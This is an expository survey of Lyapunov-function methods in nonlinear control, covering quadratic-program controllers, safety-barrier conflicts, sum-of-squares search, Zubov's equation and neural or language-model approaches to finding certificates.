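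$$\min_u \tfrac12\|u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a(x) + b(x)u \le -W(x).$$

This is a quadratic program: it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. The allowed actions fill one side of a line or plane, and the solution is the smallest of them. If $a + W \le 0$, the system already makes enough progress and the agent does nothing. Otherwise, if the action is a single number, the solution is $u = -(a+W)/b$. Where $b = 0$, the action cannot affect how fast $V$ changes, so a solution exists only if $V$ already falls at a rate of at least $W$.

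With $W = x^2$, the example gives $u = -(x^3+x)$, which is $-2$ at $x = 1$, and the closed loop is $\dot x = -x$. *Unifying Controller Design for Stabilizing Nonlinear Systems with Norm-Bounded Control Inputs* (Li, Sun and Weiland, 2024) shows that Sontag's formula solves the same program with $W = \sqrt{a^2+\|b\|^4}$. Sontag's formula applies a nonzero input whenever $b \neq 0$, even if the system would approach the goal without one. For $\dot x = -x^3 + u$ at $x = 2$, the program with $W = x^2$ gives $u = 0$, while Sontag's formula gives $u \approx -0.246$.

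Krstić and Bhan get a family of policies by amplifying the program's action. A larger action in the same direction makes $V$ fall faster, and the designer sets the amplification by choosing how much to penalise large actions.

A computer can solve a program like this fast enough to control a machine as it moves. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) report in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that walking robots and scale-model cars have run such controllers 200 to 1,000 times per second.

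The agent holds its action constant between solutions, which breaks the assumption behind $\dot V < 0$. In the example at $x = 3$, the program gives $u = -30$. If the agent holds that action for a quarter of a second, the state passes zero and reaches $-3$, where $V$ is back at its starting value. Holding it longer raises $V$ above that value. Sontag's definition of stabilisation for sampled policies therefore includes a maximum time between decisions, which depends on how far away the agent starts and how close it has to get. The other remedy is to model each held step as one discrete-time transition and require $V(f(x,u)) < V(x)$. That condition is generally not linear in $u$, so the program becomes harder to solve.

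### Limits on the size of actions

Real motors limit the size of an action. If that limit is $\gamma$, the lowest achievable rate of change of $V$ is $a - \gamma\|b\|$, so some action lowers $V$ exactly when $\gamma\|b\| > a$. Li, Sun and Weiland write this test with $\ge$, which also admits states where the best action only keeps $V$ constant.

With a limit of 1.5, the example requires $1.5|x| > x^4$, or $|x| < 1.145$. The certified region shrinks from the whole line to the states with $V$ below about 0.655. No other function would enlarge it, because at $x = 1.2$ the strongest action still leaves $\dot x = 1.728 - 1.5 = 0.228$, and the state escapes under every policy. In other systems, the choice of $V$ can be what shrinks the region, and a different function may recover some of it.

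The table compares the policies. The second column gives the action that holds the state still, so any useful action has to be more negative than that.

| State | Holding action | Sontag's formula | Program with $W = x^2$ | Lin–Sontag formula, limit 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.640 | −0.625 | −0.559 |
| 1 | −1 | −2.414 | −2 | −1.235 |
| 3 | −27 | −54.17 | −30 | No action works |

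The last column uses a formula by Lin and Sontag that keeps the action within the limit wherever some action within the limit would decrease the function. For a limit of 1, the formula divides Sontag's action by $1 + \sqrt{1+\|b\|^2}$. Other limits require only a change of units.

If we add the limit to the quadratic program as a constraint, the program has no solution once $|x|$ exceeds about 0.861, because decreasing $V$ at the rate $x^2$ would require an action beyond the limit. Between 0.861 and 1.145 the agent could still make progress, but more slowly. So an infeasible program doesn't prove that the agent is stuck, and the remedy is to lower $W$. Li, Sun and Weiland also mention letting $V$ rise at a rate of up to a small $\delta$. That makes the program solvable in more states, but we lose the proof of arrival in the states where $V$ actually rises.

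### Vehicles that cannot move sideways

Unlimited power doesn't remove every obstruction. Sontag describes a shopping cart with position $(x_1,x_2)$ and heading $\theta$, which can roll at speed $u_1$ and turn at rate $u_2$:

$$\dot x_1 = u_1\cos\theta,\qquad \dot x_2 = u_1\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta = u_2.$$

The cart has to reach the origin facing along the $x_1$-axis. At $(0,1)$ with $\theta = 0$, it faces the right way but is directly beside the goal. Every action there gives $\dot V = 0$ for $V = \tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2+\theta^2)$, because only sideways motion would reduce $V$ and the cart can't move sideways.

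Choosing a different differentiable $V$ can't solve the problem. By Brockett's condition, a policy that is continuous, including at the goal, can stabilise the system only if states and actions near the goal can produce every sufficiently small velocity. The cart doesn't meet this condition because it can't produce a velocity with $\dot x_1 = 0$ and $\dot x_2 = \varepsilon \neq 0$ near the goal. Setting $\dot x_1 = 0$ requires $u_1\cos\theta = 0$. For headings near zero, this means $u_1 = 0$, so $\dot x_2 = 0$ as well.

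The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which the closed loop would have if a continuous policy stabilised the cart. Along the edge of a small sublevel set of that function, all motion would point inward. Adding a weak constant sideways drift to the dynamics would leave the motion at the edge pointing inward, so the set would remain forward-invariant, and a fixed-point theorem would guarantee a resting point inside it. At that point the cart would have to cancel the drift by moving sideways, which it can't do.

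This also excludes a differentiable control-Lyapunov function. The cart stays put when it takes no action, so scaling down an action that lowers $V$ gives a smaller action that also lowers $V$. Such a function would therefore have the small control property, and Sontag's formula would yield the continuous policy that Brockett's condition rules out.

Passing Brockett's test doesn't prove that a continuous policy exists. *On necessary conditions for feedback stabilizability* (2026) compares the test with Coron's condition, which is stronger but harder to use.

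People park cars, so the goal is reachable, and the remedies all give up some part of "a continuous policy of the current state":

- **Let the policy jump.** Clarke, Ledyaev, Sontag and Subbotin proved that sampled, discontinuous feedback can stabilise any system that can reach the goal from every start with suitably bounded actions and overshoot. The matching control-Lyapunov function is continuous but can have creases where it has no gradient.
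- **Let the policy depend on time.** Coron showed that smooth policies that repeat periodically work for a broad class of systems like the cart. According to Todorovski, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Robot Parking by Feedback*, these policies tend to oscillate and can be sensitive to delays.
- **Give the policy memory.** A hybrid policy switches between modes and remembers which one it is in. Some designs make the vehicle zigzag.
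- **Change the coordinates.** Todorovski and colleagues describe the vehicle by its distance $\rho$ from the target and two angles. Driving at speed $k\rho\cos\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the angle between the heading and the direction of the target, gives $\dot\rho = -k\rho\cos^2\gamma$. The distance shrinks unless the target lies exactly to one side, and the steering takes care of that case.

The last approach gives smooth policies with strict control-Lyapunov functions, but the angles are undefined at the target. The policy still jumps in ordinary coordinates, and the proof establishes convergence but not stability, because the vehicle's heading may first have to swing through a large angle however close to the target it starts.

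### When progress and safety conflict

An agent that also has to avoid unsafe states can add a second constraint to the program. The constraint is $\dot B \le -\alpha B$ for some $\alpha > 0$, where $B$ is a barrier function that is at most zero in safe states. $B$ may rise while it is well below zero but not once it reaches zero. Even if each constraint can be satisfied on its own in every state, there may be states where no action satisfies both.

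Ames and colleagues study cruise control, where the car should reach a set speed while its distance $D$ in metres to the car ahead stays at least 1.8 times its speed $v$ in metres per second. Suppose the set speed is 24, both cars are travelling at 20, and the gap is exactly 36 metres. The car must accelerate to reduce $V = (v-24)^2$, but accelerating would raise $B = 1.8v - D$ above 0 and so violate the distance requirement.

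*Universal Formula Families for Safe Stabilization of Single-Input Nonlinear Systems* (Wang and Krstić, 2026) gives an exact test of whether the two requirements are compatible in systems with one action variable. When the requirements push in opposite directions, one sets a lower bound on the action and the other an upper bound, and they are compatible if and only if the lower bound is below the upper. If every state passes this test, an explicit formula gives a policy that satisfies both requirements.

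Ames and colleagues resolve the conflict by making only safety compulsory:

$$\min_{u,\delta}\ \|u\|^2 + p\,\delta^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot V \le -cV + \delta,\qquad \dot B \le -\alpha B.$$

The slack $\delta$ lets the program miss its progress target, with a penalty set by $p$. In the cruise example, the car stays at 20 until the road clears, as a driver would want. But whenever $\delta$ exceeds $cV$, the constraint no longer forces $V$ to fall, so it no longer proves that the car will reach the goal set.

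The agent can then stop permanently away from the goal. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) demonstrate this in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* with a point that can move in any direction, $\dot x = u$. The goal is the origin, $V = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac12x_2^2$, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at $(0,3)$. Points that approach from above settle at $(0,4.5)$, on top of the obstacle. Going round either side would first raise $V$, which grows quickly with sideways displacement, so the program's optimal solution is to use slack and stay put.

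With $V = \tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ instead, the top of the obstacle becomes an unstable balance point, and only a path that arrives exactly along the centre line gets stuck. In a space with round obstacles, a continuous policy that depends only on the current state can do no better. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) notes that each obstacle forces at least one such balance point. Sontag illustrates the problem with a dog separated from a cat by a wall. Somewhere behind the wall, the dog's choice must switch abruptly between left and right.

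*A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) shows when a progress function $V$ and a barrier $B$ must conflict. If the safe set is closed and bounded, and mild conditions hold at the goal, then a $V$ and $B$ that are compatible with a margin exist exactly when a single differentiable function certifies both progress and safety, with the safe set as one of its sublevel sets. A sublevel set of such a function can't have a hole, so if an obstacle sits in the middle of the safe region, every choice of $V$ and $B$ conflicts somewhere on the region's boundary.

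Where there is no such hole, merging the two functions can remove the conflict. In a second 2026 paper, *Construction of Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions from CLF–CBF Pairs*, Wang and Krstić combine $V$ and the barrier into a single function that grows without limit as the state approaches the unsafe boundary. They show that a merged function can satisfy the decrease condition everywhere and still fail, because it puts too little weight on the barrier near the boundary and stays finite there.

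When an obstacle is in the way, the policy needs memory or a jump. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) switches between a goal-seeking mode and an avoidance mode, and proves that the agent reaches the goal from every safe start. A gap between the switching thresholds keeps the agent from switching rapidly back and forth. Reis and colleagues instead rotate $V$ as the agent nears the obstacle. Their theorem rules out resting points on the obstacle's edge but doesn't prove that the agent reaches the goal, although all the paths in their simulations did.

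Action limits can make even the compulsory safety constraint impossible to satisfy. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 54 metres behind one travelling at 20, would have to brake at 5.6 metres per second squared to keep $B$ from rising. If it can brake at only 3, the program has no solution, however much slack is allowed. In two of the cruise-control scenarios in *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), the combined program became unsolvable for this reason soon after the start and remained so. Ames and colleagues avoid the problem by building the braking limit into the barrier, so that the car starts to slow down earlier. For the car described above, an extra 3.5 metres of distance is enough if the car ahead keeps its speed.

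## Finding a function when the equations are known

Sontag's formula and the quadratic programs both start from a function $V$ that is already known. Once the policy is fixed and the closed-loop equations are known exactly, finding $V$ is a purely mathematical problem. No method solves it for every system, but for large classes of systems we know that a suitable $V$ exists.

### When a function must exist

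If the agent reaches the goal in finitely many steps from every starting state, a ranking function exists, because the number of steps remaining serves as one.

A function cruder than the exact number of steps remaining is often easier to handle. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by replacing the pair $(a, b)$ with $b$ and the remainder of $a$ divided by $b$, until the second number is zero. It takes eight steps from $(55, 34)$ but only three from $(55, 33)$, so the exact count is irregular. But a remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so $V = b$ falls by at least one at every step until it reaches zero. This proves the algorithm stops, although the bound of 34 steps it gives for $(55, 34)$ is loose.

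In the worst case, no algorithm can calculate the exact number of steps to the goal. For example, the state could be the program and memory of an idealised computer, and the goal could be for the program to halt. The number of steps is finite exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every program.

If the agent approaches its goal without ever reaching it, the step count is infinite, and proving that a Lyapunov function exists is harder. Lyapunov's theorem derives stability from a function, so mathematicians call theorems that derive a function from stability converse theorems. Kellett (2015) writes in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* that these theorems had largely settled the existence question for differential equations by the end of the 1950s. They assume asymptotic stability, which means that paths starting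 close to the goal stay close and converge to it. José Luis Massera proved in 1949 that if $f$ has continuous derivatives and doesn't depend on time, an asymptotically stable goal point has a continuously differentiable $V$ with $\dot V < 0$ around it. In 1956 Jaroslav Kurzweil assumed only that $f$ is continuous and obtained a $V$ with derivatives of every order. With such an $f$, several paths can leave the same state, and all of them must converge.

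A policy must be stable as well as convergent to have a Lyapunov function. For example, suppose a parking policy always parks the vehicle, but swings it through a large angle even from starts arbitrarily close to the target. This policy has no Lyapunov function in ordinary coordinates.

Massera built $V$ by adding up a measure of distance along the whole future path:

$$V(x) = \int_0^\infty G(\|\phi(t,x)\|)\,dt,$$

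where $\phi(t,x)$ is the state reached from $x$ after time $t$. For a stable linear system, squared distance works as $G$, just as it did in the infinite sum that solved the Lyapunov equation. For $\dot x = -x^3$ it doesn't. The path from $x$ is $x/\sqrt{1+2x^2t}$, whose square shrinks only like $1/(2t)$, so the integral is infinite. Massera's lemma guarantees that some $G$ shrinks fast enough near zero. Here $G(s) = s^4$ gives $V = x^2/2$. In general, though, evaluating the integral requires the paths, which the Lyapunov method was meant to avoid.

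### A quadratic from the linearised system

The cheapest practical method treats the system as linear near the goal. Consider a mass with friction on a spring whose pull weakens as it stretches:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + \tfrac13x_1^3 - x_2.$$

Dropping the cubic term leaves a linear system, and solving its Lyapunov equation gives $V = \tfrac32x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2$. With the cubic term restored,

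$$\dot V = -(x_1^2+x_2^2) + \tfrac13x_1^3(x_1+2x_2).$$

The last term is at most $0.45(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$, so $V$ decreases at every nonzero state with $x_1^2+x_2^2 < 20/9$. The largest certified sublevel set is about $V < 3.85$, which extends to 1.60 on the $x_1$-axis. No Lyapunov function could extend it past $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ on that axis, where the spring stops pulling the mass back.

The method depends on the eigenvalues of the linearised system. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the goal is unstable and no Lyapunov function exists. If the largest real part is zero, linearisation doesn't determine whether the goal is stable. For example, $\dot x = -x^3$ and $\dot x = x^3$ both linearise to $\dot x = 0$, but solutions of the first converge to zero, while nonzero solutions of the second move away from it.

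### Sums of squares

Sum-of-squares programming can find a Lyapunov function when the dynamics are polynomial. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is NP-hard already at degree four, as Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) note in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, so no fast general algorithm is likely. But a polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative, and a computer can search for such a sum efficiently. The method therefore looks for a polynomial $V$ such that both $V$ and $-\dot V$ are sums of squares.

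Take $\dot x = -x^3 + xy^2$ and $\dot y = -y^3$, whose linearisation is zero. With $V = \tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$,

$$-\dot V = x^4 - x^2y^2 + y^4.$$

The middle term is negative, so the sign of the whole isn't obvious. Since $x^2\cdot y^2$ and $(xy)^2$ are the same, we can write the polynomial as $z^\top Qz$ in many ways, with $z = (x^2, xy, y^2)$ and

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -\lambda \\ 0 & 2\lambda-1 & 0 \\ -\lambda & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

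for any number $\lambda$. A sum of squares exists if some choice of $\lambda$ leaves $Q$ with no negative eigenvalues, which here means $\tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1$. Choosing $\lambda = 1$ gives $-\dot V = (x^2-y^2)^2 + (xy)^2$. Both squares are zero only at the origin, so $V$ falls everywhere else and every path converges.

In a real search, the coefficients of $V$ are unknown too. They enter $\dot V$ linearly, so the whole search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. A sum of squares may be zero away from the goal, so solvers usually add a small margin, such as requiring $V$ to be at least a small multiple of the squared distance to the goal.

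The same method can prove decrease in a limited region. For $\dot x = -x + x^3$ and $V = x^2$, we have $-\dot V = 2x^2 - 2x^4$, which is negative when $|x| > 1$. To prove decrease for $|x| \le r$, we subtract from $-\dot V$ a sum of squares times $r^2 - x^2$, which is nonnegative in that region, and check that the remainder is also a sum of squares. Subtracting $2x^2(r^2-x^2)$ leaves $2(1-r^2)x^2$, which is a square for every $r < 1$. This proves convergence from every starting point between $-1$ and $1$.

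The computation grows steeply with the number of state variables. For a degree-four $V$ and cubic dynamics, $Q$ can need 56 rows with five variables and 1,771 with twenty. The search can also miss a valid Lyapunov function, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree, but for which the sum-of-squares search fails at that degree. They also prove that a search at some higher degree succeeds if the system is homogeneous, meaning that every term in $f$ has the same degree, or if it has two variables and meets a mild extra condition.

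### Zubov's equation

Both methods may certify only part of the region of attraction. Vladimir Zubov found an equation whose solution marks out all of it. Choose a running cost $h(x)$ that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and let $U(x)$ be the total cost along the path from $x$. With a suitable $h$, this total is finite for starts that converge and infinite for all others. Then $W = 1 - e^{-U}$ lies below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. Since $U$ falls at the rate $h$,

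$$\nabla W(x)\cdot f(x) = -h(x)\,(1-W(x)), \qquad W(0) = 0.$$

This is Zubov's equation. For $\dot x = -x + x^3$ with $h = 2x^2$, the solution is $W = x^2$ between $-1$ and $1$. $W$ reaches 1 exactly at the two resting points that bound the region.

Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, gives an example where a seemingly reasonable cost fails. Every path of $\dot x = -x - x^5$ converges to zero, but the cost $x^2$ gives $U = \tfrac12\arctan(x^2)$, which never exceeds $\pi/4$. Distant states move inward so fast that starting farther out adds almost no cost. The sublevel sets of $U$ at levels $\pi/4$ and above are therefore unbounded, and $W$ never approaches 1. Liu avoids this by using a cost that, away from the goal, is at least a fixed multiple of $1+\|f(x)\|^2$. Because $1+\|f\|^2 \ge 2\|f\|$, the total cost then grows with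 the distance the state travels.

Zubov's equation rarely has a closed-form solution, since $U$ again depends on the whole future path. Researchers now often train neural networks to approximate the solution.

### Stable systems that no polynomial can certify

The converse theorems guarantee a smooth function, but a sum-of-squares search looks only at polynomials. Ahmadi, Krstić and Parrilo showed in 2011 that this can rule out every valid function, using the system

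$$\dot x = -x + xy, \qquad \dot y = -y.$$

Every path converges to the origin. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, prove this with the Lyapunov function $V = \ln(1+x^2) + y^2$. Both that paper and Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), show that no polynomial works by comparing a candidate's value at two points on the same path. A path from $(k, k)$ reaches $(e^{k-1}, 1)$ after time $\ln k$. For $k = 10$, $x$ rises from 10 to about 8,100 while $y$ falls to 1. Any Lyapunov function must decrease along the path, so it must be lower at $(e^{k-1}, 1)$ than at $(k, k)$. A polynomial fails this requirement for large $k$, because its value at $(e^{k-1}, 1)$ grows exponentially in $k$, while its value at $(k, k)$ grows only like a power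 of $k$.

This rules out a polynomial Lyapunov function for the whole plane, but linearisation still gives a quadratic one near the goal. In 2018, Ahmadi and El Khadir found a degree-seven system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function even in a small neighbourhood of the goal. Neither example was homogeneous, and Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that stable homogeneous systems always have a polynomial Lyapunov function.

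Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved the conjecture. Their system has two variables, cubic terms and whole-number coefficients. In terms of the distance $r$ from the origin and the angle $\theta$, it is

$$\dot r = r^3(-1+5\cos2\theta), \qquad \dot\theta = r^2.$$

The state circles the origin. Its distance $r$ from the origin can grow 34-fold during part of each turn, but it shrinks by a factor of about 535 over a full turn. The function $H = r^2e^{-5\sin2\theta}$ corrects for these swings and falls at the rate $2r^2H$.

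A homogeneous polynomial can't correct for swings this large. Such a polynomial has the form $r^{2N}p(\theta)$, and it never rises only if $w = 1 - 5\cos2\theta - g$ is never negative, where $g = p'/(2Np)$. The proof uses second Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly a function varies at the frequency of $\cos2\theta$. Since $w$ is nonnegative and averages 1, its coefficient is at most 1 in size. The coefficient of $g$ is less than 1 in size for polynomials of every degree. The two coefficients would have to add up to $5/2$ in size to match $5\cos2\theta$, but their sum is less than 2 in size.

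The same argument rules out every Lyapunov function that equals a convergent power series near the goal, so raising the degree of a sum-of-squares search won't produce even a local proof for this system. The result still holds if we replace $-1$ and 5 with $-a$ and $b$, provided that $a > 0$ and $|b| \ge 2(a+1)$. Liu and Fitzsimmons discovered the system using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro and checked the main theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

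Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a rational Lyapunov function, meaning a ratio of polynomials. For any fixed degree, an algorithm can decide whether a suitable one exists, so trying each degree in turn eventually succeeds on every stable system of this kind.

However, no algorithm can determine when to give up the search for a Lyapunov function. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved Vladimir Arnold's conjecture that no algorithm can decide whether paths starting near the resting point of a polynomial system stay near it. Korda turned each input of a fixed computer into a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the computer halts on that input. The simulated computer restarts with a longer time limit whenever it runs out of time, and the restarts push the state outward. If the computer halts,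 the number of restarts is limited, which limits how far they push the state.

Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, extended the undecidability result to convergence from every starting point. It holds for homogeneous systems of every odd degree from three up, given enough variables. So no formula computable from a system's coefficients can bound the degree of the rational Lyapunov functions to try. These theorems concern whole classes of systems, and a particular system may still have an easy proof of convergence.

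### Models trained to propose formulas

Mathematicians usually guess the form of $V$ from experience, and several groups have trained AI models to do the same. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a model to translate a system's equations into a formula for $V$. They needed a large set of systems with known Lyapunov functions, which didn't exist, so they generated a random $V$ first and then built a system for it by combining motion that lowers $V$ with motion along its level sets. They then simplified the equations to hide how they had made them.

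A model trained on a million such polynomial systems solved almost all held-out examples of the same kind. Because it might only have learned to reverse the construction, the researchers also tested it on random systems that a sum-of-squares solver could certify. The model solved 73% of these, and adding just 300 solver-made examples to the training set raised this to 83%.

On random systems with no known Lyapunov function, a model trained on the mixed data found one for 11.8% of those with two or three equations and 10.1% of those with two to five. The sum-of-squares program found them for 1.1% and 0.7%. The researchers had removed systems with an obviously unstable linearisation, but nobody knows how many of the rest were stable, so even a perfect method might have scored far below 100%. They also gave 25 master's students half an hour to solve three problems each. The students solved 9%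 of their problems, while the model solved 84% of the full set those problems came from. However, SOSTOOLS, a standard sum-of-squares package, could already solve every problem in that set.

In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a new model for each system. They found local Lyapunov functions for systems with up to ten variables.

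Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, stopped asking the model for numbers. A small language model proposes only the terms, such as $x_1^2$ or $x_1e^{x_1}$. Since $V$ and $\dot V$ are linear in the coefficients, a convex program can then fit them at up to 2,000 sampled states. If all 50 proposals fail, a local search adds, removes or swaps terms. The researchers ran this search on new systems that the model had failed to solve, and trained the model on what it found. Every method in their comparison had five minutes per system:

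| Method | Synthetic systems solved (of 600) | Published systems solved (of 109) |
|---|---|---|
| SOSTOOLS | 174 | 68 |
| 2024 transformer, complete formulas | 141 | 41 |
| 2024 transformer, terms only | 263 | 59 |
| Language model without special training, terms only | 126 | 78 |
| SLyM | 326 | 92 |

Separating terms from coefficients nearly doubled the 2024 model's score on the synthetic systems without retraining the model. SOSTOOLS can't handle the 200 synthetic systems that aren't polynomial. Of the other 400, SLyM solves 218 and SOSTOOLS solves 174.

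The published systems are a weaker test. For the softening spring, SLyM proposed $x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ on the disc $x_1^2+x_2^2 \le 2.2$, but the quadratic from linearisation also falls throughout that disc. For another system, SLyM found $x_1^4+x_2^4$, but squared distance also works. Some of these textbook systems may also have been in the language model's original training data, which would help to explain its score of 78 without special training.

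Neither benchmark directly measures proofs that a system reaches its goal set. Alfarano and colleagues require only that $V$ never rises, which proves that paths stay bounded; proving convergence then requires LaSalle's principle. Fu and colleagues also define a Lyapunov function as one that never rises, although their fitting step aims for a strict decrease. They count some systems as solved based on formulas that passed numerical screening but have no formal proof, so these formulas remain candidates. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts a formula only after a solver or Lean has proved every condition.

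## Training a neural network to be the function

The search methods in the previous section fix the form of $V$ in advance, as a polynomial or a sum of chosen terms. A neural network restricts the form much less. It computes $V(x)$ by alternating matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the matrix entries, called parameters, to reduce a loss that measures how badly $V$ violates the Lyapunov conditions. A second network can serve as the policy, and the same training can adjust both.

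*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) outlines the history of this approach. Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a policy and a Lyapunov function together in 2019 for continuous-time systems, using a solver to find states that violated the conditions. In 2021, Dai and colleagues moved to discrete-time systems whose dynamics were themselves neural networks. Wu and colleagues extended the method to general nonlinear dynamics in 2023 and used gradients to find violations with less computation. In 2024, Yang and colleagues used a faster verifier and handled agents that see only sensor readings.

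### The loss

For a goal at the origin and a closed loop $g$, the loss that Ledesma Martin and Pauli use at a sampled state $x$ is

$$\beta\max\bigl(0,\; m\min(\|x\|, r) - V(x)\bigr) + \max\bigl(0,\; V(g(x)) - V(x) + \delta\bigr).$$

The first term penalises $V$ where it is less than $m$ times the distance to the goal, or less than $mr$ at distances beyond $r$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the second term, which penalises any step that doesn't lower $V$ by at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a step that lowers $V$ from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.05 to the loss, and a step that lowers it to 1.8 adds nothing. The condition $V(0) = 0$ needs no term, because $V$ is the network's output minus its output at the goal.

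Without the margins, the loss would be zero for $V = 0$ everywhere, and for any $V \ge 0$ paired with an agent that never moves.

*PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler failure in continuous time, where the loss of Chang and colleagues penalises only positive values of $\dot V$. The paper's example function is $V = x^2 + \sin^2(\pi x)$. If the policy always moves the state downhill, so that $\dot x = -V'(x)$, then $\dot V = -V'(x)^2$ is never positive and the loss is zero at every state. But $V$ has a second dip at about $x = 0.90$, and every path that starts above about $0.56$ ends there. Training then stalls because the loss is already zero.

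A fixed margin $\delta$ exposes the dip but can't be met very close to the goal. $V$ can't go below zero, so it can't fall by $\delta$ in one step from a state where $V(x) < \delta$, and the loss stays positive at samples there. Verification is also difficult near the goal, because the true decrease shrinks to zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the goal from the check, and note that the result then doesn't prove convergence to the goal point itself.

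### The training loop

Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the policy network for 1,000 rounds to imitate a linear controller.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train $V$ for 500 rounds.
3. Train the policy and $V$ together for another 500 rounds.
4. Send both to a verifier. If it finds violating states, add them to the training data and return to step 3.

In steps 2 and 3, the program also searches for new violations every ten rounds and adds them to the data, a method called counterexample-guided training.

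The linear controller in step 1 is $u = -Kx$. To find the matrix $K$, the program linearises the dynamics around the goal and minimises a weighted sum of squared distances and squared actions along the future path. This controller stabilises the system near the goal, so training starts from a policy for which some $V$ is valid at least locally. A randomly initialised policy usually makes the closed loop unstable, which leaves no valid $V$ for step 2 to find. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from a random start often fails.

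Random samples tend to miss violations that fill only a small part of the training region, so the program has to search for them. If violations fill 0.01% of the region, 1,000 random samples miss all of them about 90% of the time. The program starts at random states and uses gradient ascent on $V(g(x)) - V(x)$, repeatedly moving each state in the direction that raises this quantity fastest. If a step would take a state outside the region, the program moves it to the nearest point inside. Any final state other than the goal where $V(g(x)) - V(x)$ isn't negative is a counterexample.

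Gradient ascent can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one, so a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that $V$ is a Lyapunov function.

### Networks that are positive by construction

If the network's design guarantees that $V$ is positive away from the goal, the verifier doesn't have to prove it. *Hyperlyve* (2026) shows that proving positivity for a plain ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Such a network is made of flat pieces, and its only minimum can be at the goal only if a corner of those pieces lies exactly there, which is unlikely to happen by chance during training.

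The simplest design adds a corner by hand. If $N$ is any network, then

$$V(x) = \max(0,\, N(x) - N(0)) + \varepsilon\|x\|_1$$

is zero at the goal and at least $\varepsilon\|x\|_1$ elsewhere, where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. A variant restricts $N$ to be convex by keeping some of its weights nonnegative, so the sublevel sets of $V$ are convex too.

A third design, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network or PLNet, transforms the state with a network $G$ and takes half the squared distance to the transformed goal, $V(x) = \tfrac12\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2$. $G$ multiplies the distance between any two states by a factor between $\mu$ and $\nu$. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\nu = 2$, $V$ always lies between 0.125 and 2 times the squared distance to the goal, so no sublevel set can extend more than four times as far from the goal in one direction as in another.

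The PolarNet design of Zhong and colleagues also squares the length of a transformed state, but only requires the transformation to be smooth and invertible. Each layer keeps some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute how to rescale and shift the others, so every layer can be undone. The resulting $V$ has zero slope only at the goal, which rules out false dips like the one at 0.90. A margin is still needed, because $\dot V$ is also zero wherever the agent stands still. In discrete time, a valid $V$ may have such dips, because a single step can jump out of one.

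Liu also builds in the decrease near the goal. The anchored network has the form $V(x) = V_0(x)\,e^{N(x) - N(0)}$, where $V_0$ is a function already certified near the goal, such as the quadratic from the linearised system. Close to the goal, the exponential is almost 1, and the term it adds to $\dot V$ shrinks faster than $\dot V_0$. So $V$ decreases in some neighbourhood of the goal for any network parameters, though they affect the neighbourhood's size.

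The policy needs a guarantee of its own, that it keeps the agent at rest at the goal. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that two earlier methods had missed this. The published code of Chang and colleagues forces the action at the goal to be zero, but a vehicle following a circular path has to keep steering. In a later method's published controller for a simple mass, the action at the goal was 0.37 when it should have been 0. The goal was therefore not a resting point, and no Lyapunov function could prove convergence to it. Li and colleagues use

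$$u(x) = c\tanh\bigl(N(x) - N(0) + \tanh^{-1}(u^*/c)\bigr),$$

which always equals the correct action $u^*$ at the goal and never exceeds the limit $c$.

### Sampling on both sides of the boundary

In their tutorial on the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier, Li and colleagues write that counterexample-guided training usually needs a carefully designed starting point and that the finished networks can be hard to verify. The 2025 paper addresses the first problem by adding a stage before the search for counterexamples.

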